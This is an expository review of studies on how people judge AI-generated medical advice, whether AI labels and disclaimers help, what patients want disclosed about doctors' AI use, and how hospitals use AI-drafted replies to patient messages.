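Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how people respond to medical answers from doctors and from AI. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. By their ratings, 56% of the AI answers counted as accurate and 44% as inaccurate. The researchers picked 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones, all of similar length. They used these in three online experiments with 100 people each, and every participant read ten answers.

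In the first experiment, people guessed who had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for the doctors' answers, 53% for the AI's accurate answers and 50% for its inaccurate ones. They felt about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

In the second, participants didn't know the source and imagined they had asked the question themselves. Apart from the first row, the table gives average ratings from 1 to 5.

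| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People were almost as willing to follow the AI's inaccurate answers as its accurate ones, and the 0.15-point difference could be due to chance. In one sample pair, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", wording that wouldn't alert a patient who didn't already know the answer.

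The abstract of the final version of MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* reports "a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice" and that participants would "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention". The second claim is harder to accept, because participants were not significantly more inclined to seek care after inaccurate answers than after the others, and seeing a doctor is often the best thing to do after bad advice.

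In the third experiment, participants read that a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI had written all ten answers. The label mostly made little difference, including to whether people would follow the advice, but it did affect trust. People trusted the AI's accurate answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's than under either of the other labels. The doctor label made no clear difference to trust in the inaccurate answers. Taken at face value, this means an honest AI label works against its purpose, because it lowers trust in accurate answers but not in inaccurate ones.

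A hospital shouldn't put much weight on that, because only about 33 people saw each label, and each read only three or four answers of each kind. The study could easily have missed an effect on the inaccurate answers. In the much larger experiment by Landrum and colleagues, naming an AI as the source lowered people's willingness to recommend the advice by about the same amount whether the advice was expected or surprising. All of that advice was accurate, but the even drop matches the assumption in the invented example.

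The way Shekar's study sorted answers is also open to doubt. An answer with three "maybe" verdicts and one "yes" counted as inaccurate, although no physician had called it wrong. These physicians also apparently knew that an AI had written the answers. When other physicians rated the answers without knowing the source, they found the AI's about as accurate as the doctors'. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been passable, and the people who accepted them may have been less gullible than they seem.

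GPT-3 is older than ChatGPT, and current models make far fewer mistakes. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models, because those also fabricate information. This is plausible for the findings about readers' ability to judge medical advice, since a better model doesn't give readers more medical knowledge, and its remaining errors may even be harder to spot.

### Errors that readers do notice

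Later studies found a wider gap, at least when the errors were obvious. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about five common problems. Ten answers were right and five were wrong. Average willingness to follow the advice, calculated from the published figures for each answer, was 5.1 out of 7 for the right answers and 3.1 for the wrong ones.

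Some of the wrong answers were very wrong, such as telling a person with recurring heartburn to "just ignore it" because heartburn is never dangerous. Only 11% of participants thought this was accurate, but 36% believed a more plausible error, that a headache with disturbed vision was probably caused by eye strain or dehydration.

The answers also differed in tone and in whether they carried a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the advice did not replace a professional opinion. The results for disclaimers were mixed. Among answers with a disclaimer, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89%.

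This was a survey, not a randomised experiment, so it can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer. Everyone saw the same answers in the same order, the disclaimers varied in wording, and six of the seven were attached to right answers. The seventh was attached to a wrong answer about heartburn. After reading that answer, 88.7% would have sought a second opinion, compared with 87.8% after wrong advice about chest pain that had no disclaimer, so people were probably reacting to the advice itself. The researchers also judged accuracy themselves, without asking a clinician.

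Hedging didn't make answers sound less confident. Participants rated the tentative answers 5.0 out of 7 for confidence and the confident ones 4.9. The right answers averaged 5.4 and the wrong ones 4.0, so people may hear confidence in advice they already believe. Friendliness could matter more than hedging. According to Век's Russian news report *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a chatty, humanlike bot made false health advice more convincing in an experiment with 477 adults. Checking the facts protected people, but only about half did so.

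Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, showed people a patient's real discharge instructions beside an AI's version, which either kept the facts or changed several important details. The altered version changed three details in the first experiment, with 338 students, and six in the second, with 563 online workers. Both groups trusted the correct version more. But among online workers who depended on AI to an average degree, the difference was only 0.20 points on a five-point scale, even though they could check the AI's version against the original beside it. Bolding the important passages, including all six errors, made no clear difference.

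People who said they depended heavily on AI showed a smaller difference in trust between the correct and altered versions. In the second experiment, the difference was 0.46 points smaller for each extra point on the five-point dependence scale. By this estimate, somebody less than half a point above average in dependence would trust both versions equally. The trust scale may explain part of this, because it included the statement "I trust AI tools", which a heavy user might endorse whatever the text said. Ahmed and colleagues didn't measure what anyone would do with the information.

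### General warnings and specific ones

An AI label on a message is a very general warning. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

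In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing and colleagues tested the same disclaimer and other measures on people who read a misleading AI-generated article about cutting taxes for the rich. According to Blanchard and colleagues, warnings about the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not make the article's false claims less influential. If those readers had been asked only about trust, the warnings would have seemed to work.

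Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A patient may doubt a message but follow it anyway because she has no time to phone the clinic, or because she phones and gets no useful reply. Most studies in the review recorded only whether people relied on the answer, so when a warning failed, it is hard to tell at which of these steps it failed.

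More specific help worked better. In one study, describing where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers because it made the answers easier to check. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. These findings suggest that "the AI could not see your results from other hospitals" would work better in a patient portal message than "AI helped write this", though nobody seems to have compared the two wordings with patients.

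One blunt warning did make people less likely to follow wrong advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted samples by their mix of dark and light cells, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the advice was wrong, people who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy made errors 29% of the time. The error rate was 20% among people told that the AI was 80% correct and 13% among those told that it was 20% wrong, although the two statements are equivalent. The warning didn't make people less likely to follow correct advice, so the calibration gap grew by about 16 points.

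Those participants could look at the cells and judge for themselves. A patient can check a message about her dose against the bottle, but she can't check one that says a spot on her lung can wait a year. Similarly, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect AI advice. A label is therefore most likely to help patients who know something about their condition or can check the message against something else.

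### What people decide after talking to a chatbot

The largest of these studies is the trial mentioned earlier, in which LLMs did well alone but badly when members of the public used them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to assess as if they were at home. One group could use any source, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Everyone else was given a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios.

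People made the right choice about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those who had a chatbot and those who didn't. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for people with one. When given the full scenario, the models recommended the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average.

The chatbots mentioned about 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed 1.3 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were right. The small difference between the two percentages suggests that participants were not good at telling the right suggestions from the wrong ones.

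All of the chatbot users knew they were talking to an AI, and they still struggled to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. The trial had no group that believed a doctor was answering, so it can't show whether knowing helped a little. In one pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A label saying that AI wrote the advice would have been accurate for both answers, so it couldn't have shown which one was wrong.

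A few people tested the chatbot's advice. One appears to have deliberately withheld a symptom and used it later to check the suggestions. Someone else was reassured because "the AI seemed pretty confident". In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and a label on the reply could not fix that.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had phased out the model they tested and that newer ones were significantly better at health questions, citing internal data on how often the models made mistakes. That is good reason to expect better advice, but it doesn't show whether people have become better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

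### No test against real health outcomes

No published study appears to have tested whether labelling health advice as AI-written changes people's health. Blanchard and colleagues found few real-world studies even of how people handle errors made by an organisation's AI.

Researchers can measure patients' real decisions. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot* reports a small randomised trial of a chatbot that explains genetic testing for hereditary cancer. Of the 15 patients offered the chatbot, 11 had the test, compared with one of the 13 who weren't. But the trial couldn't test whether labels stop people following wrong advice, because all the chatbot's users knew what it was and the researchers found no incorrect information in its conversations.

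A trial of labels would have to include wrong advice, but doctors can't knowingly send it to patients, so researchers would have to wait for errors to occur naturally. Suppose 2% of AI-drafted messages contain an error that the patient could catch, and that patients catch 30% of these errors without a label and 40% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, a trial would need about 350 wrong messages in each group, or about 35,000 messages in all. Clinicians would have to check every message and correct the errors that patients missed before those errors caused harm.

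A cheaper study would recruit patients who agree to receive practice messages through their own portal, some with planted errors, and record who phones the clinic. The patients would worry less than they would about a real result, but researchers could still see what they did with wrong advice.

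## What patients want to know and how they judge doctors who use AI

Most Americans say they want their doctors to tell them when they use AI, but people give lower ratings to a doctor who mentions using it and are less willing to book an appointment. A clinic that tells patients it uses AI may therefore lose some of them. Nobody knows yet whether telling patients improves their decisions.

### What people tell pollsters

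In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults how important it was "that a doctor or other healthcare provider tells you if they are using" AI in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% called this extremely or very important, 16% called it somewhat important, and 7% thought it wasn't important.

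About half the sample also said whether a provider "should tell you if artificial intelligence (AI) is being used" for each of six tasks (question list, Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who said yes was 81% for making a diagnosis and for analysing scans, 80% for explaining lab results, 72% for taking notes, 64% for ordering refills and 56% for scheduling appointments. No question covered messages, but a reply about a raised liver enzyme is much like explaining a lab result. A third said the clinic needn't tell them about scheduling, so they weren't simply saying yes to everything.

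Earlier polling that worded the question differently also found strong demand for notification. *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,021 adults in the summer of 2023, who rated how true the statement "It is important that I am notified about the use of AI" was for their own care. Of these, 62.7% chose "very true" and 4.8% "not at all true". Three of the four answers expressed some agreement, which probably raised total agreement a little. People aged 60 and over felt more strongly than those under 30, averaging 3.57 out of 4 compared with 3.14.

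When people can choose between notice and permission, most want permission. In Verasight's November 2025 survey of 1,000 adults, *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare*, 54% wanted to give permission each time AI was used for clinical purposes such as diagnosis, 32% wanted only a notice each time, and 14% wanted neither. The majority wants more than most of the ethical arguments for disclosure support. Those respondents may not have considered how often they would be asked in a hospital that uses dozens of AI tools.

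Patients know little about how often providers use AI. In the Pew survey, 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% weren't sure. Healthcare Dive compares these answers with a government figure that 71% of nonfederal acute care hospitals in the US used predictive AI in 2024. That figure doesn't cover AI that writes text, and some patients at those hospitals may not encounter the predictive tools. Even so, many of the patients who said no provider had used AI in their care are probably wrong.

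People can want to know about AI use without objecting to it, and poll results on whether they object depend heavily on the question. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which over half were comfortable with AI making such decisions if a clinician could review and override them. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about a quarter were comfortable with providers using AI, but nearly a third were neutral, so not everyone outside the comfortable group was opposed.

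### What patients say when they can explain themselves

A poll can't show why people want the information. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues interviewed 16 men with prostate cancer and 11 physicians in Belgium. They asked the men to imagine an AI tool that would help doctors read scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies.

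Several men saw no need to know whether their doctor used AI. One compared the doctor to a plumber and said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted the doctor to tell him, so he would know that the opinion was the doctor's own but influenced by AI. A third wanted to be able to refuse an operation if he didn't trust the AI's part in the decision. The men who trusted their doctor most tended to care least about the tools, while those who liked to stay in control wanted more information.

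The men agreed much more about responsibility. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. They were also more willing to forgive a doctor's mistake than an AI's, apparently because a doctor can explain what went wrong and answer for it. For these patients, a notice that names the responsible doctor would probably be more useful than one that only mentions AI.

The physicians disagreed. Some thought patients had a right to know when AI contributed to a decision. One radiologist feared that mentioning it would make a clear report confusing. Others worried about false alarms, because a tool that rarely misses a cancer also marks many harmless spots. A patient who sees those marks may become anxious or ask for a biopsy that his doctor thinks he doesn't need.

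Sixteen volunteers from one hospital can't show how common each view is. Most were retired, and the wider group of 51 patients they came from trusted hospitals a great deal. But the interviews do show that some people see no benefit in knowing, even about a tool that could affect whether they have a biopsy. A survey might not reveal this, because someone who has never thought about the question can easily tick "very important". In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, about two-thirds of 42 heart patients said it was important to hear about every use of AI, but in focus groups some said they didn't need to know about minor uses such as scheduling.

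### When an app explains the operation

An LLM could take over part of the consent conversation before surgery, so the public's view of consent matters too. Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, told 376 people in Britain about Robin, who needed gallbladder removal. Everyone read the same conversation about risks and alternatives, written by GPT-4. The researchers randomly attributed it to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an app called Consent-GPT. In each version, Robin signed the form and the surgeon approved the paperwork before operating.

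Most people accepted the consent as valid whether the surgeon, the junior doctor or the app had explained the operation. Among those who read about the surgeon, 98% agreed at least somewhat that it was valid, compared with 96% for the junior doctor and 88% for the app. Satisfaction differed much more. When they imagined themselves as Robin, 97% said they would have been satisfied with the surgeon and 93% with the junior doctor, but only 60% with the app. Many people evidently think consent can be valid even if they would dislike the process.

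People didn't mind the surgeon delegating the conversation, as long as it went to another doctor. They cared more about what Robin had heard than about who said it. If Robin had a complication that the conversation had covered, they mostly thought Robin had no good reason to sue. Median agreement that suing was justified was 20 out of 100 for the app and 10 for either doctor. When nobody had mentioned the complication, the medians rose to 81 for the app, 75 for the surgeon and 71 for the junior doctor.

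The experiment changed more than the name, though. Robin met the doctors in person for ten minutes on the morning of the operation, but could use the app at home at any time in the previous two weeks. The extra time should have raised satisfaction with the app, but the lack of face-to-face contact probably lowered it. Some of the dissatisfaction may therefore be about talking to a screen, and participants might also have been dissatisfied with a surgeon who explained everything by email. The participants were also young for a study of surgery. The researchers call the sample representative for age, but the median was 32 and nobody was over 60.

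### The AI-use penalty

The *AI-use penalty* is the lower rating people give a clinician who is said to use AI. It differs from the effect of labeling a message, because people are judging the doctor rather than a text. Reis, Reis and Kunde, who had earlier put three labels on the same medical advice, measured this penalty in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*.

In a January 2025 experiment, 1,276 American adults saw an invented advert for a family doctor. One group's advert didn't mention AI, while the other groups' adverts said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table gives the average ratings out of 5.

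| What the advert said about AI | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Used for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Used for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Used for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating. A doctor who used AI only for paperwork was rated 0.22 points less trustworthy, nearly as large a drop as for one who used it to choose treatments. Willingness to book an appointment fell most for the two medical uses, but none of the differences between the three uses was statistically significant.

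These effects are modest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 61% chance that a random person who saw no mention of AI would be keener to book than one who read about diagnostic AI. This hardly matters for a practice with plenty of patients, but it could matter for a new one that has to advertise.

An advert is also an unusual place to learn that a doctor uses AI. Practices advertise what they are proud of, so readers may have assumed that AI was a large part of this doctor's work. They knew almost nothing else about the doctor, whereas a patient who hears about an AI scribe (software that writes up the visit) from a doctor she has seen for ten years can also judge the doctor by those years of visits.

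### "Never uses AI" and no mention of AI

Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, ran a similar experiment in November 2025 with 1,030 American adults. Each person rated adverts for three family doctors. Half the participants saw adverts for doctors who used AI tools for diagnosis and treatment, and the rest saw adverts for doctors who never did.

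Participants saw the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were less willing to book with them, recommend them or follow their treatment plans, and more inclined to get a second opinion. They would also travel less far, pay less and wait fewer days for an appointment. The doctor's age, gender and race made no clear difference to the size of these effects.

The researchers chose the "never uses AI" group because people who read nothing about AI may differ in what they assume. Some will think that the doctor uses it and others that she doesn't. Saying "never" removes that uncertainty, but it also changes what the experiment measures:

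gap between "uses AI" and "never uses AI" = gap between "uses AI" and no mention + gap between no mention and "never uses AI"

Only the first gap on the right shows what a doctor loses by telling patients she uses AI. The second shows what a doctor might gain by promising to avoid AI, much as a "no artificial colours" label can help sell jam. A doctor who uses AI can't honestly make that promise, so she can only choose between telling patients and not mentioning it. For her, the 2025 experiment is the better guide, and the 2026 one may overstate what she would lose.

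It's hard to say by how much. Rough calculations from the published statistics give a drop in willingness to book of about 0.55 standard deviations in 2026, compared with 0.40 for diagnosis and 0.41 for treatment in 2025. But each participant in the 2026 study rated three doctors, and averaging three ratings removes some random variation, which makes a difference look larger on this measure. The two studies also used different adverts and scales. Researchers would need to test all three versions in the same experiment to separate the penalty from the bonus.

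The "never" group rules out one possible explanation of the 2025 result, that people reacted to any mention of AI, perhaps because the topic annoys them or seems out of place in an advert for a doctor. In 2026, both groups read a sentence about AI, and the doctors who used it still did worse.

The penalty was larger among participants under 45 on every measure except wanting a second opinion. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirming. They suggest that younger people know more about AI's limits. Another possible explanation is that people who already ask a chatbot about their symptoms see less reason to pay a doctor who does the same, but nobody has tested this.

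This finding casts doubt on the expectation that the penalty will fade as people get used to AI. In Handler and colleagues' survey, 36.6% of people who had used AI for health trusted it a lot or a great deal to interpret test results, compared with 10.4% of the others. But people who like AI are more likely to try it, and Handler and colleagues say they can't tell whether the trust or the use came first. Opinion may even be becoming less favorable. In polls for Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), the share of adults open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while use of AI grew.

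### What the doctor does with the AI

A doctor might use AI to outline a blood vessel on a scan or to name the disease. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, tested whether patients care about the difference. They asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in the images, which the researchers call descriptive support, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis.

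In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. When the AI suggested a diagnosis, people also found the doctor less trustworthy and felt more strongly that their circumstances might be overlooked, but they were not significantly less willing to follow the advice (5.62 when it highlighted features and 5.42 when it suggested a diagnosis).

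The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. Some doctors looked at it together with the images, while others formed their own opinion first. A diagnosis suggested by the AI lowered trust only when the doctor looked at everything together. When the doctor had formed an opinion first, people rated the two kinds of support about equally. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor.

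With AI-drafted messages, the LLM normally writes first and the doctor reviews the result, which is the reverse of the order that reassured these participants. A clinic could instead have the doctor decide on the advice before the LLM words it, and truthfully tell patients that it does this. It is uncertain whether this would reassure patients as much with messages as it did with eye scans, but it would also make a confidently worded draft less likely to mislead the doctor.

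Patients may also learn that the AI disagreed with their doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex". Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot. People found the recommendation more credible when CareBot agreed, but they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier when it disagreed.

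Dr. Alex was itself a chatbot playing a human doctor, so everyone had a similar session. The effects appeared only among the more than half of participants who found Dr. Alex humanlike. The researchers didn't control who found the doctor humanlike, so those people may have differed in other ways, such as being more trusting. Even so, the AI's agreement helped the doctor, which suggests that patients gave its opinion some weight and don't simply dislike AI. Its disagreement raised the most doubt among people who consider machines more accurate than humans.

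The Penn State team suggests that doctors explain why the AI might be wrong, for example because its training data came mostly from patients unlike this one. That would make the doctor look more active. The team also suggests saying that "one of the tools" has raised some points worth exploring. This suggestion is more doubtful, because it would soften the disagreement partly by hiding the AI's involvement, which most patients say they want to know about.

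Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, studied which safeguards make AI more acceptable. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two visits. The researchers varied the features of the visits at random so they could estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a visit.

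| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on data representing the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
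| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not approved | 11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | Not certified | 11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | 7.8 |

People cared a lot about both accuracy and having a clinician present. If the effects add up, they would slightly prefer having a clinician present and an AI as accurate as a general practitioner (37.5 points) to having no clinician and an AI more accurate than specialists (32.5). Learning that the AI had been trained mostly on data from wealthy white men made no clear difference compared with learning nothing about the data. People may have assumed the worst when they had no information, or may not have seen why the training data mattered for a rash.

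All the visits involved AI, so the experiment can't show whether any of these safeguards would restore a doctor's ratings to the level of a doctor who doesn't mention AI. It does suggest that saying only that the clinic uses AI leaves out what would reassure people most. Clinics can't always provide that information, because they often don't know how their tool compares with a specialist, and the FDA doesn't review every medical AI.

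### Why people ask and then mark the doctor down

Most people want doctors to tell them about AI, yet on average people think less of a doctor who does. Some people probably both want to be told and think less of the doctor who tells them, but the polls and experiments used separate samples, so only a study that puts both questions to the same people could measure the overlap. An average can fall because a minority reacts strongly, so the people who mark the doctor down could all be people who don't much mind whether they are told. In the Pew survey, 28% did not call it extremely or very important that doctors tell them. If only people like them had penalised the doctor who used AI for paperwork, each would have had to lower the trust rating by about 0.8 points out of 5, which is possible. To explain the drop in willingness to book with a doctor who used AI for treatment, each would have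 had to lower their rating by more than 1.5 points. That seems unlikely, especially as people who don't care about AI have little reason to penalise a doctor for using it.

A simpler explanation is that there is no conflict, because patients may ask about AI for the same reason people ask about the ingredients in food, so that they can avoid some of them. On this view, the penalty shows that patients found the information useful, and a clinic that stays silent to avoid the penalty is withholding something its patients would act on. If so, the penalty should depend on what the AI does. The German experiments and the study of safeguards support this, since people in both responded to details. The 2025 adverts fit less well, because using AI for paperwork reduced trust in a doctor nearly as much as using it for treatment.

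People may instead take a doctor's use of AI as a sign that she is less skilled, less interested in patients or simply lazy. Reis and Choi's team favours an explanation of this sort, in which patients think the doctor is outsourcing her judgement, but did not test it. The results on timing fit this explanation well, because a doctor who forms an opinion before using AI has not outsourced it. The Penn State finding about laziness also fits, although in that study people judged the doctor harshly because the AI disagreed, not because she used it. It is hard to separate this explanation from the previous one with ratings alone. Researchers could tell some participants that the AI is excellent and the doctor careless, tell others the reverse, and see which matters more.

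The wording of the polls probably exaggerates the conflict. It's easy to agree that doctors should tell you, and pollsters rarely mention that this could mean longer forms or take up a doctor's time. The Belgian patient who compared his doctor to a plumber shows that some people feel no need for a notice. But the polls' wording can't explain the penalty itself, which appeared without anyone asking participants whether they wanted to know.

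Only 16% of Americans think a provider has used AI in their care, so when a doctor's advert doesn't mention AI, many readers may assume the doctor doesn't use it. A doctor who tells patients about using AI is then at a disadvantage to one who may use the same software without mentioning it. If every practice told its patients, people would have fewer seemingly AI-free doctors to prefer, and the disadvantage might shrink, though it would still be greatest for the first practices to tell them.

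None of the experiments included patients who found out later that their doctor had used AI without telling them. A clinic considering not telling patients needs to know how they would react to finding out, because avoiding disclosure only makes sense if disclosure would do the clinic more harm than being found out.

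## AI-drafted replies in hospitals

Hundreds of healthcare organisations have software that drafts replies to patients' messages, and some don't tell patients about it. Their main safeguard is that a clinician reviews each draft before it goes out. In most studies of live use, clinicians ignore most of the drafts and edit nearly all of those they use. In a simulation, however, doctors missed about two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors.

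Hospitals want software that drafts replies because patients send far more messages than they used to. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that messages from patients rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Office visits rose too, so the messages don't seem to be replacing appointments.

### From the patient's question to the reply

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers seven live studies, all of the same drafting tool from Epic, which makes the MyChart patient portal. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool worked at a large Dutch hospital in Groningen in 2024.

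Suppose the patient with the raised liver enzyme writes to ask whether she should stop her statin. The software puts her message into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, the instructions the LLM receives. The software adds her message to the prompt and includes selected facts from her record, such as her age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. GPT-4 then writes a draft. The hospital set the randomness of its word choices to zero so that the same prompt would give much the same draft each time.

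The doctor sees the patient's message and the AI draft together and chooses whether to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The doctor can't send the draft straight from that screen, and hospital rules require a review first. The extra step makes the doctor open the draft, but software can't make the doctor read it carefully.

Hospital staff revised each prompt three to six times and tried every version on at least 20 old messages. Six physicians then tested the tool for three months in a dummy system. Dutch caused less trouble than they had expected, although one early draft turned "hearing loss" into "no ears". All specialties used the same prompts. An agreement with Epic stops the hospital from publishing them, so patients and outside researchers can't check the LLM's instructions.

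A draft can also contain errors because the LLM has little information about how the hospital works. At UC San Diego Health, some drafts included advice to see clinicians from other hospital systems, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Automated Response Technology Integrated into EMR and Physician-Patient Communication* (2025).

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues print one AI draft beside the reply the doctor sent. The patient had had norovirus and was due to send in a stool sample. The draft said that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and suggested waiting that long before sending the sample. The doctor advised waiting four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high, and added a line of sympathy that the draft lacked: "How annoying that you have had stomach flu."

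### How often clinicians use the drafts

New York University ran one of the largest live studies, following more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. When clinicians and other staff saw an AI draft, they chose "Start with Draft" 19.4% of the time. The study's abstract, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), adds that 75 health professionals took part and that use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its prompts.

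Other American hospitals had similar results. In three live studies in the systematic review, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the 17.5% study, use reached 35.8% in a later period when nurses had joined, but clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and describes the same pattern, in which clinicians used few drafts and nearly always needed to edit them.

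Groningen looks like an exception, because 100 clinicians there sent 919 replies over 16 weeks and started 58% of them from the AI draft. They had all volunteered and completed a training course, which probably explains some of the difference. But when Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared the words in each draft with those in the final reply, less than 10% matched in 302 of the 529 replies that began as drafts. Only the other 227, or 25% of all replies, kept more of the draft than that.

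That 25% may be too low. The researchers also measured overlap a second way, and by that measure a typical reply in the "less than 10%" group shared 58% of its words with the draft, compared with 16% for replies started from a blank page. So somewhere between a quarter and just over half of the replies took a fair amount of their wording from the LLM. Use of the drafts also varied widely between departments. Neurologists started 95% of their replies from the draft and oncologists 21%, though the number of messages in each department was small.

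At NYU, staff were more likely to use drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians preferred concise, neutral text, while support staff were more open to a warm tone. Physicians at UC San Diego valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point, although some found the tone too nice. Examples in the systematic review show these physicians keeping the LLM's pleasantries and making substantive changes to the rest.

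This is a problem for the argument that a doctor makes a draft their own by reviewing it. The doctor can correct the medical information, but reviewing the draft can't make its kind words sincere.

### Whether the drafts save time

Checking a draft carefully uses up some of the time the draft saves, which is a problem for a hospital that wants both careful checks and time savings. The Groningen figures separate the time spent reading from the time spent writing. They are medians, so those rows don't add up exactly to the totals.

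| | Blank reply | Draft, at least 10% kept | Draft, less than 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds from last viewing the message to starting a reply | 34 | 53 | 54 |
| Seconds from starting the reply to sending it | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Total seconds | 157 | 153 | 171 |
| Words in the reply | 34 | 54 | 37 |

Clinicians who kept the draft wrote faster but took longer to begin, presumably because they had more to read. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Patients got a longer message for the same amount of work, which they may value. Clinicians who started from the draft and then discarded most of it were the slowest.

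Over four weeks in the summer of 2023, researchers at UC San Diego compared 52 primary care physicians who had access to AI-drafted replies with 70 who didn't. The physicians with access spent more time reading messages and no less time replying.

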